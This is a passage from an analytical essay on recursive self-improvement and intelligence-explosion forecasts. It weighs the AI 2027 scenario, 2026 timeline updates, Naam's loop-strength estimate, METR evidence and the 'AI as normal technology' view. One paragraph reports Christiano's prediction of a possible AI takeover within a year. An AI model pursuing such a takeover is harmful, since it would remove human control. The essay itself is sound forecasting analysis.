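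The paper argues that a larger workforce would matter because AI progress would probably slow dramatically if today's researchers were ten times fewer or ten times slower. That slowdown is plausible, but it does not establish that ten times more researchers would speed progress up by a similar factor. A company that lost 90% of its staff would leave chips idle, whereas if its staff grew tenfold, people would have to wait for chips.

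### AI 2027 as a worked example

AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Eli Lifland and two colleagues, describes how this loop might unfold and puts dates on each stage. It follows a fictional company called OpenBrain, whose competitors are three to nine months behind. For each stage, the scenario gives a progress multiplier, which is the pace of algorithmic progress with AI's help divided by the pace without it. A multiplier of 1.5 means that OpenBrain achieves in one week what would otherwise take a week and a half. The multiplier takes into account time spent waiting for experiments but excludes growth in computing power.

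| Date in AI 2027 | System | Ability | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | Codes well under careful management | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | Almost matches top research engineers, but has the research taste of a below-average OpenBrain scientist | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | Codes better than any person | 4 |
| Mid-2027 | Agent-3, improved | Does most of OpenBrain's research and development | 10 |
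| September 2027 | Agent-4 | Does AI research better than any person | 50 |

AI 2027 describes a scenario that reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027, even though it assumes that bottlenecks absorb most of the extra labour AI provides. In March 2027, OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 copies of the best human programmer, each working 30 times faster than a person, but algorithmic progress is only four times faster because coding is only part of the research. Agent-4 runs as 300,000 copies at about 50 times human speed, but it speeds up algorithmic progress only 50 times because all the copies need chips for their experiments.

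They also allowed for diminishing returns. Suppose that ordinary research halves the cost of training a model of some fixed ability once a year, and the multiplier then jumps to 100. The cost would halve every 3.65 days, perhaps five to ten times in all, then level off as researchers ran into the limits of what is possible. The burst would last a few weeks and produce five to ten years of ordinary progress.

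The authors considered the story well grounded only through the end of 2026, because they could extend existing trends that far. Their account of 2027 was roughly their median guess, and they thought events could plausibly run up to five times slower or faster.

### The forecasts of 2026

By August 2026 even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave only a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) before 2029. On November 10 the group moved its forecasts earlier again, towards its original dates. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported that all of them now thought an SAR would probably arrive during 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. They put the chance that AI would be able to do all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

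A METR report on Anthropic influenced them most. From it they inferred that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as it had historically, which they estimated put reality five months ahead of AI 2027. The scenario's multipliers are larger, but they cover only algorithms, whereas METR estimated the pace of AI progress as a whole.

Several things weaken the new forecast. METR's central estimate of the total acceleration was a doubling, but METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. The forecasting model had also failed to predict the result. Even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance of so large a speed-up by November, and the group could not confidently explain the error. The group then adjusted the model to fit METR's result and used it again, alongside simpler projections of recent trends, most of which gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. The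 simpler projections are some reassurance because they do not all depend on the model that failed, but they all assume that a very recent trend will last.

Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of an SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and thought some people were overreacting. Without a slowdown, he would still be surprised to see nothing close to an SAR by the end of 2028.

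Paul Christiano's forecast attracted attention because he had been the best-known defender of a slow take-off. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued against the sudden jump that Yudkowsky expected. He reasoned that before anyone builds an AI that is superb at improving AI, someone will build one that is slightly worse at it, and people will already be using that one everywhere. He defined a slow take-off as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He still expected AI to transform the world sooner than Yudkowsky did, because imperfect systems would cause much of the change.

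In November 2026, according to Mowshowitz, Christiano predicted very rapid progress very soon, with a possible AI takeover within six to twelve months, and called for a pause until alignment and security were in much better shape. Mowshowitz presents this as a response to the METR report. The new forecast is compatible with half of Christiano's 2018 argument, since AI did become useful in research gradually, and AI companies were using it for most of their coding well before it could replace their researchers. The economic half of the argument has held up less well. Doubling world output in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, several times the actual rate, so an explosion in 2027 would begin before the broad economic transformation he had expected first.

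Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, expressed a similar view in *Import AI 455* in May 2026, before the METR report appeared. He put the chance of "no-human-involved AI R&D" by the end of 2028 at 60% or more. He meant an AI that could plausibly build its own successor without help, which is close to Anthropic's strict definition of recursive self-improvement. He did not expect this in 2026, but he thought a small model might train its successor from start to finish within a year or two.

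Clark relied on public test results. On SWE-Bench, which tests whether models can fix real software faults, the best score rose from about 2% in late 2023 to 93.9%. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether they can reproduce published research by getting its code to run, it rose from 21.5% to 95.5% in fifteen months. Models did less well at improving a small language model through further training, a task more central to AI development. The best scored 25% to 28%, while versions that professional teams had prepared scored 51%. Clark concluded that AI could already automate much, perhaps all, of AI engineering, but that it was unclear how much research it could automate.

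Clark's main doubt was about creativity. He thought that AI could not yet invent radically new ideas, but also that the field seldom needs them. Most progress comes from making a working system larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. He wrote that uncreative systems could still advance themselves, only more slowly than inventive ones, so he could be right about automation by 2028 even if no intelligence explosion follows. His evidence on creativity quickly became outdated. The best mathematical example he had in May was an attempt on about 700 of Paul Erdős's problems that yielded 13 solutions, one of them mildly interesting. Levent Alpöge's computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, developed with Claude and described in the previous section, followed six months later.

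### The cautious version and its four frictions

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, published by Chan and colleagues on September 28, 2026, is the most prominent statement of the case and one of the more guarded. Its 22 authors include Clark, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, noted that the group considers an explosion far from certain and drew attention to the seniority of its industry signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist and Microsoft's chief scientific officer.

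The paper concludes that a coherent path to a software intelligence explosion exists and that the evidence is consistent with it, but gives no probability. It judges that the productivity gains from automation were not yet large enough to set off an explosion, though newer systems were probably approaching that level. It also names four frictions that could prevent a runaway feedback loop.

Diminishing returns are the most familiar obstacle. In chip-making, farming and drug development, keeping up the same rate of progress has required more and more researchers as the easy discoveries ran out. Extra researchers may also duplicate one another's work. According to the paper, this friction would probably not prevent an explosion, because most available estimates of r, the returns to research effort, are above 1. If those estimates held after full automation and nothing else got in the way, progress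 would become ten times faster within about a year and a half, and a year's worth at today's pace would take about five weeks. The paper's most quoted figure comes from this calculation and depends on both conditions.

The second friction is a shortage of compute for experiments and data for training. The paper presents compute as the most serious obstacle. If useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited evidence suggests that software alone cannot produce an explosion, and nobody outside the companies knows whether experiments have to grow this way. Data is less of a concern in AI research, where an agent can test a change and see at once whether it worked, than in biology, where a model may have to wait for a slow and expensive laboratory result.

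The third bottleneck is tasks that resist automation. A theoretical analysis cited by Chan and colleagues found that sufficiently fast automation could overcome this bottleneck, but the analysis covered improvements in hardware as well as software. There is hardly any evidence about which tasks will take longest to automate.

The last friction is that automated researchers would still have to wait for long training runs. Developers can partly avoid this by repeatedly improving a model they have already trained, and more efficient training would shorten the wait, but the paper found no direct evidence on how much time either method could save.

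This paper and the AI Futures Project's November forecast differ partly because METR's report came out between them. They also make different kinds of claim. Chan and colleagues argue that governments should prepare for an explosion because it is possible and would be dangerous, and even a modest probability would justify preparing. A forecaster who says that an SAR will probably arrive in 2027 has to believe that the frictions will stay weak for another year.

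### What would have to be false

Good's missing premise has since become several narrower ones. If any of them is false, there will be no explosion, though rapid progress might continue. One is that AI will take over nearly all of the research, including choosing the experiments. By Amdahl's law, if people still did a tenth of the work at their present speed, the whole could go at most ten times faster. Another is that each doubling of cumulative research effort will continue to more than double software efficiency, even when the stock of chips hardly grows. This will turn out to be false if earlier software gains came mostly from having more chips to experiment on.

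An intelligence explosion requires each round of improvement to produce a large gain for the time it takes. Software efficiency has recently doubled every four and a half months, so an explosion that packed five years of progress into one would need about 13 doublings, or a 10,000-fold gain. A company that needed a new three-month training run for every round would get four rounds in the year, and each would have to make its software about ten times more efficient. Smaller, more frequent updates would ease that requirement if they can deliver the same total gain. Either way, a 10,000-fold improvement must be physically possible, and no one knows how much further efficiency can improve.

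The claim that an intelligence explosion is near also depends on the acceleration of 2026 continuing. Much of the evidence for that acceleration comes from a single company over a few months. If it was a one-time gain from handing coding to AI, the forecasts for 2027 will fail, as Good's forecast for the twentieth century did, though the same mechanism could still produce an explosion later.

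## The case that self-improvement is too weak to run away

Most sceptics accept that AI can help build better AI, but they doubt that each improvement makes enough further improvement possible to keep the process going. Their objections draw on economics, philosophy, measurements of AI companies at work, and doubts about whether present methods can produce a real researcher.

### Progress spread over many firms

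In 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the intelligence explosion on their shared blog. Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool, which plans to find a set of tools that help improve one another, develop them in secret, and emerge only when it is ready to take over much of the world economy. He asked why an investor should believe the plan. Tools have always helped people make better tools, but most bursts of mutual improvement soon fade. By Hanson's count, at most three in human history had changed the growth rate of the world economy.

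His real example was Douglas Engelbart, whose team developed the computer mouse and early hypertext in the 1960s. Engelbart wanted the team to use its own tools to build better tools, much as a self-improving AI would. The inventions eventually came into wide use, but the team never pulled far ahead of the rest of the industry.

Hanson argued that useful ability consists mostly of many small pieces of knowledge, and that no firm discovers more than a small share of them. Firms buy, copy and license the rest. A project that improved itself in isolation would have to make discoveries faster than everyone else combined. He therefore expected AI to transform the world gradually, as industry did. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* contrasts this with Yudkowsky's expectation that the transition would take between a few hours and a few years.

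Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools never improved the brains of the people using them, which did most of the thinking. In 2017 he added the example of AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself. It overtook every earlier version of AlphaGo within 40 days without studying human games, so it did not need knowledge gathered piece by piece from experts.

The development of language models gives both Yudkowsky and Hanson some support. One general network design has learned law, chemistry and programming, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected. But in *The sample efficiency black hole*, Dwarkesh Patel describes an industry that earns billions of dollars a year by supplying AI companies with examples of expert work. At least hundreds of experts contribute to each skill. Patel also cites an estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by only four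 months, and suggests that rivals catch up easily because data drives most progress and is easy to copy. This is close to Hanson's view that progress comes from many small contributions that leak between firms.

Even if Hanson was right, his argument counts mainly against one company or one machine leaving the others behind. AI companies that copy one another could still accelerate together, which is consistent with Hanson's forecast of much faster economic growth.

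### Intelligence, its setting and the pace of science

François Chollet, an AI researcher who created a widely used neural network library, made a broader argument in his 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He held that intelligence exists only in relation to a body, an environment and a culture. A human brain in an octopus's body would probably fail to live as an octopus. Children who grow up without human contact don't develop ordinary human abilities, and most people with exceptional IQs make no exceptional discoveries. In his view, much of what people call human intelligence lies in language, books, tools and institutions.

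If so, Good's argument goes wrong at its third step. A machine smarter than any individual isn't necessarily better than people at designing machines, because no individual ever designed one alone. It would have to outdo a research community that has accumulated knowledge and equipment.

Yudkowsky replied that human brains evolved for the savannah and went on to design spacecraft, so abilities can work far beyond the setting that shaped them. A chimpanzee raised among people still doesn't learn physics. The newer version of the explosion argument also incorporates much of Chollet's point, since the explosion would come from millions of AIs doing research, which have learned from civilisation's written record and work with a company's computers.

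The psychologist Steven Pinker makes a related objection, that intelligence is a collection of mechanisms good at some problems and not others. Alexander replies in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in any ordinary sense of the word, and that the argument for superintelligence needs no deeper concept than that. This is a fair answer to the claim that intelligences can't be compared, but it doesn't refute Pinker's further point that a system can learn about the world only through observation and experiment, which take time however clever the experimenter is.

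Chollet also pointed out that science already improves itself. Discoveries lead to better instruments and computers, which lead to more discoveries. The number of scientists and their spending have grown exponentially, yet he judged that important results have arrived at a roughly steady rate. Problems get harder, researchers spend more time keeping up with one another, and removing one obstacle exposes the next.

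The comparison with the history of science has two weaknesses. There is no agreed way to measure the importance of discoveries, so the claim that science has advanced at a steady rate is partly a judgement. And scientists' brains stayed much the same throughout that history, while an AI company would be improving its researchers. Software efficiency in AI has grown exponentially, though the companies responsible have also multiplied their staff and chips. Later authors have tried to calculate whether efficiency would keep growing if the extra effort had to come from AI itself.

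### Whether accelerating growth can last

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad takes the hypothesis to be that AI will improve at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He begins by saying that this claim needs strong evidence, because few things grow like that for long. He argues that Chalmers and Bostrom give too little reason to expect favourable early returns to persist through many rounds of improvement.

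Thorstad lists several reasons self-improvement could slow down, including ideas becoming harder to find, some components lagging behind the rest, and physical limits on hardware. His most distinctive argument is that intelligence may grow much more slowly than the resources that produce it. In chess, exponential growth in computing power has brought roughly linear gains in Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength. Computing power or software efficiency could therefore grow explosively without intelligence doing the same.

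This argument depends heavily on the choice of scale. Each additional 400 Elo points multiplies a player's expected odds of winning by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. There is no similar convention for measuring intelligence. Thorstad's definition is also demanding. AI that made five years of progress in one and then levelled off would not meet it, but would still be an intelligence explosion as Chan and colleagues define the term.

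The demand for evidence is harder to dismiss, because anyone who forecasts an explosion needs estimates of how much each improvement helps produce the next.

### Naam's calculation

Naam tried to provide such an estimate in September 2026. He concluded that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. His chart of the loop's strength draws on a model by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which multiplies three quantities:

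loop strength = return to research × response of research to AI ability × response of AI ability to software

If the product is above 1, software progress speeds up even when the company adds no people or chips. If it is exactly 1, software efficiency keeps growing by the same percentage each year. If it is below 1, growth slows down unless the company adds enough people or chips to compensate.

The return to research, which corresponds to r in the previous section, is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency triples each year. They assume that research effort also triples, because the number of staff at leading companies has grown two- to threefold a year and the stock of chips slightly more than threefold. These assumptions give a return of 1.

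The model uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to measure how ability responds to software efficiency. Each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index, which makes this term 6.5 on the model's logarithmic scale.

Nobody has directly measured the remaining quantity, which is how much research effort rises when AI gains one ECI point. Naam's *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* cites evidence from OpenAI, where researchers came to use 124 times as many tokens each but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. If experiments are a proxy for research effort, a 1% increase in AI use goes with an increase of about 0.1% in research effort, since ln 1.6 ÷ ln 124 ≈ 0.1.

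That figure covers only the quantity of AI labour, but the model must also account for its quality. Estimates that Cunningham and colleagues cite imply that one extra ECI point is equivalent to running 15% to 30% more AI. A tenth of that is 1.5% to 3% more research effort per point. Multiplying by 6.5 gives a loop strength of 0.1 to 0.2, which reproduces Naam's range.

Cunningham and colleagues use a different method and reach a milder result. They start from engineers' reported productivity gains and estimate that each ECI point has added about 9% to research productivity since coding agents appeared.

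| Quantity | From OpenAI's experiment counts | From engineers' reported productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Return to research | 1 | 1 |
| Extra research effort per ECI point | 1.5% to 3% | 9% |
| Response of ability to software | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Loop strength | 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.59 |
| Strengthening needed to reach 1 | 5 to 10 times | 1.7 times |

Suppose, for example, that software efficiency doubles, so that AI gains 4.5 points. Research effort then rises by 7% to 14% with the inputs in the middle column, and by about 50% with those in the right column. Research effort would have to double for efficiency to double again in the same time, so in both cases progress would slow without more people or chips.

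The model also deals with the scale problem in Thorstad's argument, because measuring ability differently would change the last two quantities in opposite directions and leave their product the same.

### Which input matters most

How strongly research responds to AI ability has by far the largest effect, because the two methods of estimating it give values that differ by a factor of three to six. Each method has an obvious bias. Engineers may exaggerate when they report how much AI helps them. Counting experiments misses any improvement in the experiments' quality, and a team can't run many more experiments without more chips, however good its agents are.

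The strength of the loop also depends on the rate of software progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates for frontier models of 2.5-fold to tenfold a year. With the 9% figure, the loop strength is about 0.5 at the low end of that range and 1.2 at the high end. At the rate Chan and colleagues use, a little more than sixfold a year, it is just below the threshold of 1. With the figure derived from OpenAI's experiments, it is only 0.2 to 0.4 even at tenfold progress.

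The response of 0.1 may be a lasting feature of research, or it may be low because AI still does only part of the work. If AI did all of it, so that 1% more AI labour meant 1% more research effort, the same inputs would give a loop strength of about 1 to 2, enough for progress to sustain itself. Naam's conclusion therefore holds after full automation only if something other than a shortage of researchers keeps the response low.

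Naam thinks self-improvement is too weak to run away because adding AI agents brings rapidly diminishing returns. If output grows as the square root of the number of agents, doubling output takes four times as many agents. If the exponent is 0.1, it takes 1,024 times as many. In the experiments Naam reviews, gains on hard problems flatten even faster as teams grow. Chan and colleagues, by contrast, assume that doubling effective research labour multiplies the rate of software improvement by about 2.6.

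Naam acknowledges that the experiments are few and imperfect, and his charts extrapolate their results to a billion agents. The experiments also measure how well a group solves a given hard problem, whereas Naam points out that independent jobs can scale in proportion to the number of agents. A company has thousands of separate improvements to look for, so if progress is a mass of small discoveries, as Hanson describes it, large numbers of agents would be more useful than Naam expects. Naam's argument is stronger if the loop needs a few conceptual breakthroughs, as he believes it does.

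Sceptics also argue that, even if the loop passes 1, AI may improve only some parts of the training process. By Amdahl's law, the other parts would then limit the overall gain. Cunningham and colleagues call the likely result a growth spurt, which ends unless AI also starts to improve those parts. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that for ability to grow without limit in a finite time, as in the most extreme scenarios, the duration of each trip around the loop must also fall rapidly towards zero.

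### What later evidence does to the estimate

Naam wrote that he saw no sign of acceleration. Less than two months later, METR estimated in a report on Anthropic that the pace of progress there had roughly doubled since October 2025. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes METR's guess that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it.

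A loop with a strength below 1 can still speed up progress while people and chips keep increasing. If its strength is s, one unit of progress leads to a further s, then s², and so on, for a total of 1/(1 − s). For Naam's range of 0.1 to 0.2, the speed-up is at most 1.1 to 1.25 times. If progress doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone made it 1.8 times as fast, which implies a strength of about 0.44.

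METR's central estimate suggests that the loop at Anthropic is at least twice as strong as Naam calculated, though its strength is still below 1. The bottom of METR's range, a speed-up of 1.3 times, implies a strength of about 0.2, which is compatible with Naam's figure. The top, 3 times, implies about 0.6. These values assume that the feedback has had time to take full effect. If it hasn't, or if the loop has strengthened during the year, its present strength is higher.

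METR's evidence also has gaps. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding. Critics mentioned in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* object that Anthropic's spending on compute has grown faster than its models' abilities. Chips for experiments and running agents could have contributed to the acceleration even if training compute did not.

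METR's finding also concerns well-specified tasks. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow abilities that help improve algorithms from the broader ones that matter to the economy, and show that the narrow abilities could accelerate without the broader ones. An explosion confined to narrow abilities would produce major advances in software and mathematics but far less change elsewhere.

Naam had also stressed that OpenAI's models needed human help on fairly short research tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the share of four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed unaided rose from 13% to 35% between March and October. That is quick progress from a low base, but agents still failed to complete about two-thirds of these tasks unaided. Naam has not changed his view, and argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasters' charts overstate what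 AI can do in real research.

The newer evidence therefore casts more doubt on Naam's estimate of the gap's size than on his claim that a gap exists. Cunningham and colleagues, whose estimate was already closer to the threshold, thought the loop was getting stronger and did not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. AI companies could narrow the uncertainty considerably by publishing the share of their research budgets that they spend on running AI, which none had done when the paper appeared.

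### The missing-ingredient objection

Naam's calculation treats AI ability as a single quantity that keeps rising. Other sceptics think present methods lack something that research requires, and that higher scores will not supply it. Yann LeCun has long argued that language models lack lasting memory, the ability to plan, and a proper model of how the physical world responds to actions. Gary Marcus emphasises that they are unreliable in situations unlike their training data, and wants developers to combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules.

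In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, made a more practical version of the argument in an interview with Patel, who hosts a technology podcast. Karpathy thought agents able to work like a good employee were about a decade away. One reason was that they could not learn on the job. Training sets the numbers inside a model, and using the model doesn't normally change them. An agent can consult its instructions and notes during a task, but it starts the next task no more skilled than before. A human researcher, by contrast, gets better after months of failed experiments.

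Patel held a similar view in 2025. He compared the problem to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after their first mistake and giving the next one written instructions. Even if the instructions kept improving, no student would get to practise.

A related weakness is poor sample efficiency, meaning that models need far more data than people do to learn something new. Patel estimated that a person takes in about 200 million tokens of language between birth and adulthood, while frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions, at least 50,000 times as much. Models also make hundreds or thousands of attempts at each practice task, where a student might make one or two. If every new skill requires so much material, people will have to keep supplying it, and AI will not be able to improve itself without them.

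Defenders of the explosion argument reply that a company can partly make up for a model's inability to learn on the job by giving it longer notes and retraining it often. They also argue that automated researchers might give models this ability, since improving sample efficiency is a research problem like any other.

Events since 2025 count against the objection but do not refute it. Models solved famous mathematical problems and completed longer research tasks, even though assistants still did not learn automatically from experience. LeCun and Marcus remained sceptical, but Patel changed his mind. According to Mowshowitz, by November 2026 Patel expected superintelligence by 2030.

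According to Noahpinion, Patel now argues that AI research resembles mathematics. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and three years later they solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel thinks that much of AI research, too, consists of easily reached discoveries that can be made through extreme persistence, so he expects a similar jump there. His argument could hold even if models still lack the ability he thought they lacked, as long as AI research can advance without it.

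The analogy is good for tasks such as making code run faster, where a computer can quickly check the result. It is weaker for new training methods, which may work in a small test and fail in a large one. In *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), Nathan Lambert, who also works on language models, predicted a year or more of rapid gains as coding assistants made hard engineering manageable, but argued that this would not lead to a fast take-off.

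### How shared facts lead to opposite forecasts

Patel and LeCun drew different conclusions from the same proofs, as did Lambert and AI 2027 from the same improvements in coding tools. Toner and colleagues describe a workshop, held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in July 2025, that helps explain such disagreements. Participants accepted that AI companies were using their own models for research and that this use was growing. Those with strong views still tended to expect either rapid progress to superintelligence or an early plateau, and each group could accommodate evidence that seemed to favour the other.

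At the time, models struggled to use a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expected a plateau could treat this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while someone who expected an explosion could blame poor software tools and predict a sudden improvement once developers fixed them.

Evidence of success is just as ambiguous. As AI takes over more research tasks, one person may expect it to speed up the automation of the rest. Another may reply that the automated tasks were the easiest to describe and check, so quick progress through them only means reaching the hard ones sooner. The figure of 0.1 from OpenAI's experiments could likewise be a limit on what AI labour can contribute or an early measurement of a contribution that is still growing.

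An intelligence explosion would look less likely if researchers kept finding that progress required new kinds of work that AI could not do. It would look more likely if a company began to devote most of its experimental compute to studies that AI had designed. That would suggest its managers trusted AI's judgement about research, which is the ability sceptics doubt most.

Such evidence may arrive late. Toner and colleagues rank the tasks of AI research from engineering, through running experiments and proposing ideas, to setting the direction of a whole programme. AI could improve at the lower-ranked tasks for years without showing much about its ability to do the highest, and clear signs of progress there might not appear until shortly before full automation. Participants who disagreed about almost everything else therefore broadly agreed that an explosion was possible and that preparations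 should begin before anyone could settle the argument.

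## The case that society sets the pace

Both sides of that argument look mainly at what happens inside AI companies. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor start from the hospitals, law firms and factories that would have to use the technology. In April 2025, two weeks after *AI 2027* appeared, the Knight First Amendment Institute published their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which predicts that AI will take decades to transform the economy. They also count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the word doesn't imply that AI will matter little.

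### Four stages at different speeds

Narayanan and Kapoor borrow their framework from research on how innovations spread. In that framework, researchers invent a method, companies build products from it, people learn to use the products, and then firms and professions reorganise around them and laws change. Narayanan compared AI with electricity in a July 2026 keynote, published as AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026).

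| Stage | Electricity | AI in software development |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | The principles of electromagnetism | Large language models |
| Products | Electrical appliances | Coding agents |
| Early adoption | Factory owners put electric power in place of the steam engine | Programmers learn when to rely on agents |
| Adaptation | Owners rearrange the whole factory | Possibly, firms make their own software instead of buying it |

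In a steam-powered factory, one engine drove all the machines through belts and gears. Owners who simply replaced it with an electric one were disappointed. The large gains came from using electricity's portability to arrange the machines around an assembly line, which also required firms to change how they trained and hired workers. This took 40 years. Narayanan expects AI agents sold as "drop-in replacements" for workers to disappoint in the same way, and thinks even software engineering has barely started to adapt.

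The comparison may overstate the delay. Manufacturers spent part of those 40 years working out what a good electric factory looked like, and a capable AI could help with that kind of planning. It could do less about old buildings, labour laws and managers who disagree.

Safety slows adoption further. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply to the essay, quotes some of Narayanan and Kapoor's main examples. One is a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Another is self-driving cars, which needed more than two decades of driving, collecting data and improving. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself, but car developers could not safely expand each round of road tests far beyond the last.

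The car example supports a bolder claim than slow adoption. As Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* explains, the essay implies that each advance in AI has to wait until people have widely deployed the previous one, because models need real-world experience to improve. If so, society limits AI's progress as well as its effects, and an intelligence explosion inside a company could not get far.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor now concede

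The original essay said little about automated AI research. It accepted that self-improvement might speed up AI methods without limit, but considered a gradual increase in automation more likely than a single moment of take-off. The AI Futures Project replied that its forecasts contain no such moment either, since very fast growth can be continuous.

In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor explained the omission in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology. They did not expect self-improvement to produce superintelligence, because many obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI lie outside the system, where a better design cannot remove them. They also thought the field was nowhere near self-improvement. In a footnote, they conceded that if it did happen, their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong.

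By July 2026 this condition had moved from a footnote to the opening of Narayanan's keynote. He called the framework correct "unless and until" some discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, makes AI's future effects unlike its past ones. He still argued that no milestone in a company's lab would suddenly put everyone out of work.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, and the first question on their new research organisation's agenda is how to measure AI's progress towards self-improvement. They doubt that AI can yet do open-ended research, as opposed to tasks whose results a computer can check. Their main claim is still that human and organisational change will limit the pace of social transformation more than AI's capabilities will.

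No single new model could refute that claim, because it concerns effects. A clearer test comes from Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a November 2025 joint statement by Narayanan, Kapoor and three AI 2027 authors. It defines "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt, work autonomously and coordinate at least as well as top humans. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that if companies develop and deploy such a system within a decade, their view will have failed or stopped being useful. They do not expect this, because they think strong AGI would need a feedback loop with the real world.

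### Adoption and output in 2026

About a quarter of US businesses use AI, and more than 60% of computing and publishing firms do, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). These figures don't measure how much a firm depends on AI, because a company where a few people draft emails with a chatbot counts the same as one that has rebuilt its business around agents.

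Gallup found that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter of 2026, but only 16% used it daily. Survey results also depend on the wording of the questions, so both sides can find figures that support their view. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, while Narayanan and Kapoor cite one in which about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis.

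Companies' use of AI has grown more than its effect on their profits. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was flat at 37%. Gains could still be growing at the companies that already benefit, and competition may pass other gains on to customers. Narayanan and Kapoor add that some productivity gains may benefit nobody. If both sides in a lawsuit use AI to write longer arguments, for example, each lawyer produces more but the result is no better for society.

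Output per hour, the usual measure of labour productivity, covers the whole economy but is little help in identifying causes. It grew by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, near the bottom of its range over the previous two years. Growth had been around 2.5% to 3% since late 2023. Smith (2026), in *Something feels weird about this economy*, warned against crediting that faster growth to office workers with chatbots. The biggest improvement was in manufacturing, perhaps because of demand for data centres and their computers, and firms were also running their existing machines for longer hours.

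According to 冯 (2026) in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*, Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, estimated in July that AI had added perhaps half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019, or less than a tenth of a point a year. He said that most firms had not yet used AI on a large scale. Some had become less productive for the moment because they were paying people to work out how to use it, while perhaps 10% had learned how and were seeing large gains.

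Furman expects more firms to join that last group, and thinks productivity growth could rise from 1.5% a year to about 2.5%. He does not expect the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley predict. Output per hour doubles in 28 years at 2.5% growth and in seven years at 10%.

In November, Furman (2026) estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* that building data centres had raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the effect of the accompanying stock market boom. These figures measure spending on AI and spending by people whose shares have risen, so they cannot show whether AI makes anyone more productive. Furman called the signs of a productivity gain "debatable and not large", and noted that the estimates come from a single model.

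Together, the figures support Narayanan and Kapoor's account of the present. They are much weaker evidence against an intelligence explosion, because both theories predict modest productivity figures in 2026. The AI 2027 team agreed in the joint statement that AI would spread gradually through the economy until strong AGI arrived.

### The reply that a few companies are enough

The AI Futures Project's main reply is that an explosion does not need wide adoption. The important early users are AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation, know the technology best, and can give a new model to their own researchers before they sell it. They can also change how they work faster than most hospitals could. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reported that the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision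 rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

This is a good answer to the argument from slow adoption, but it does not fully answer the claim that AI needs deployment to improve. On that claim, the AI Futures Project points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the decades that self-driving cars took reflect how inefficiently machines learned from data, which researchers may be able to fix. That shows the delay is not inevitable. But even a car that learned to drive in a day would need a long record on real roads before regulators and passengers trusted it.

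The mathematical results of 2026 favour the AI Futures Project's view, since models proved famous conjectures without first needing years of use in the wider economy. The results also came earlier than both camps expected in the joint statement, which said that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. But mathematics is unusually easy to do without contact with the world, so the results leave open whether a model could learn to run a hospital or a government department in the same way.

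### Drugs, factories and field trials

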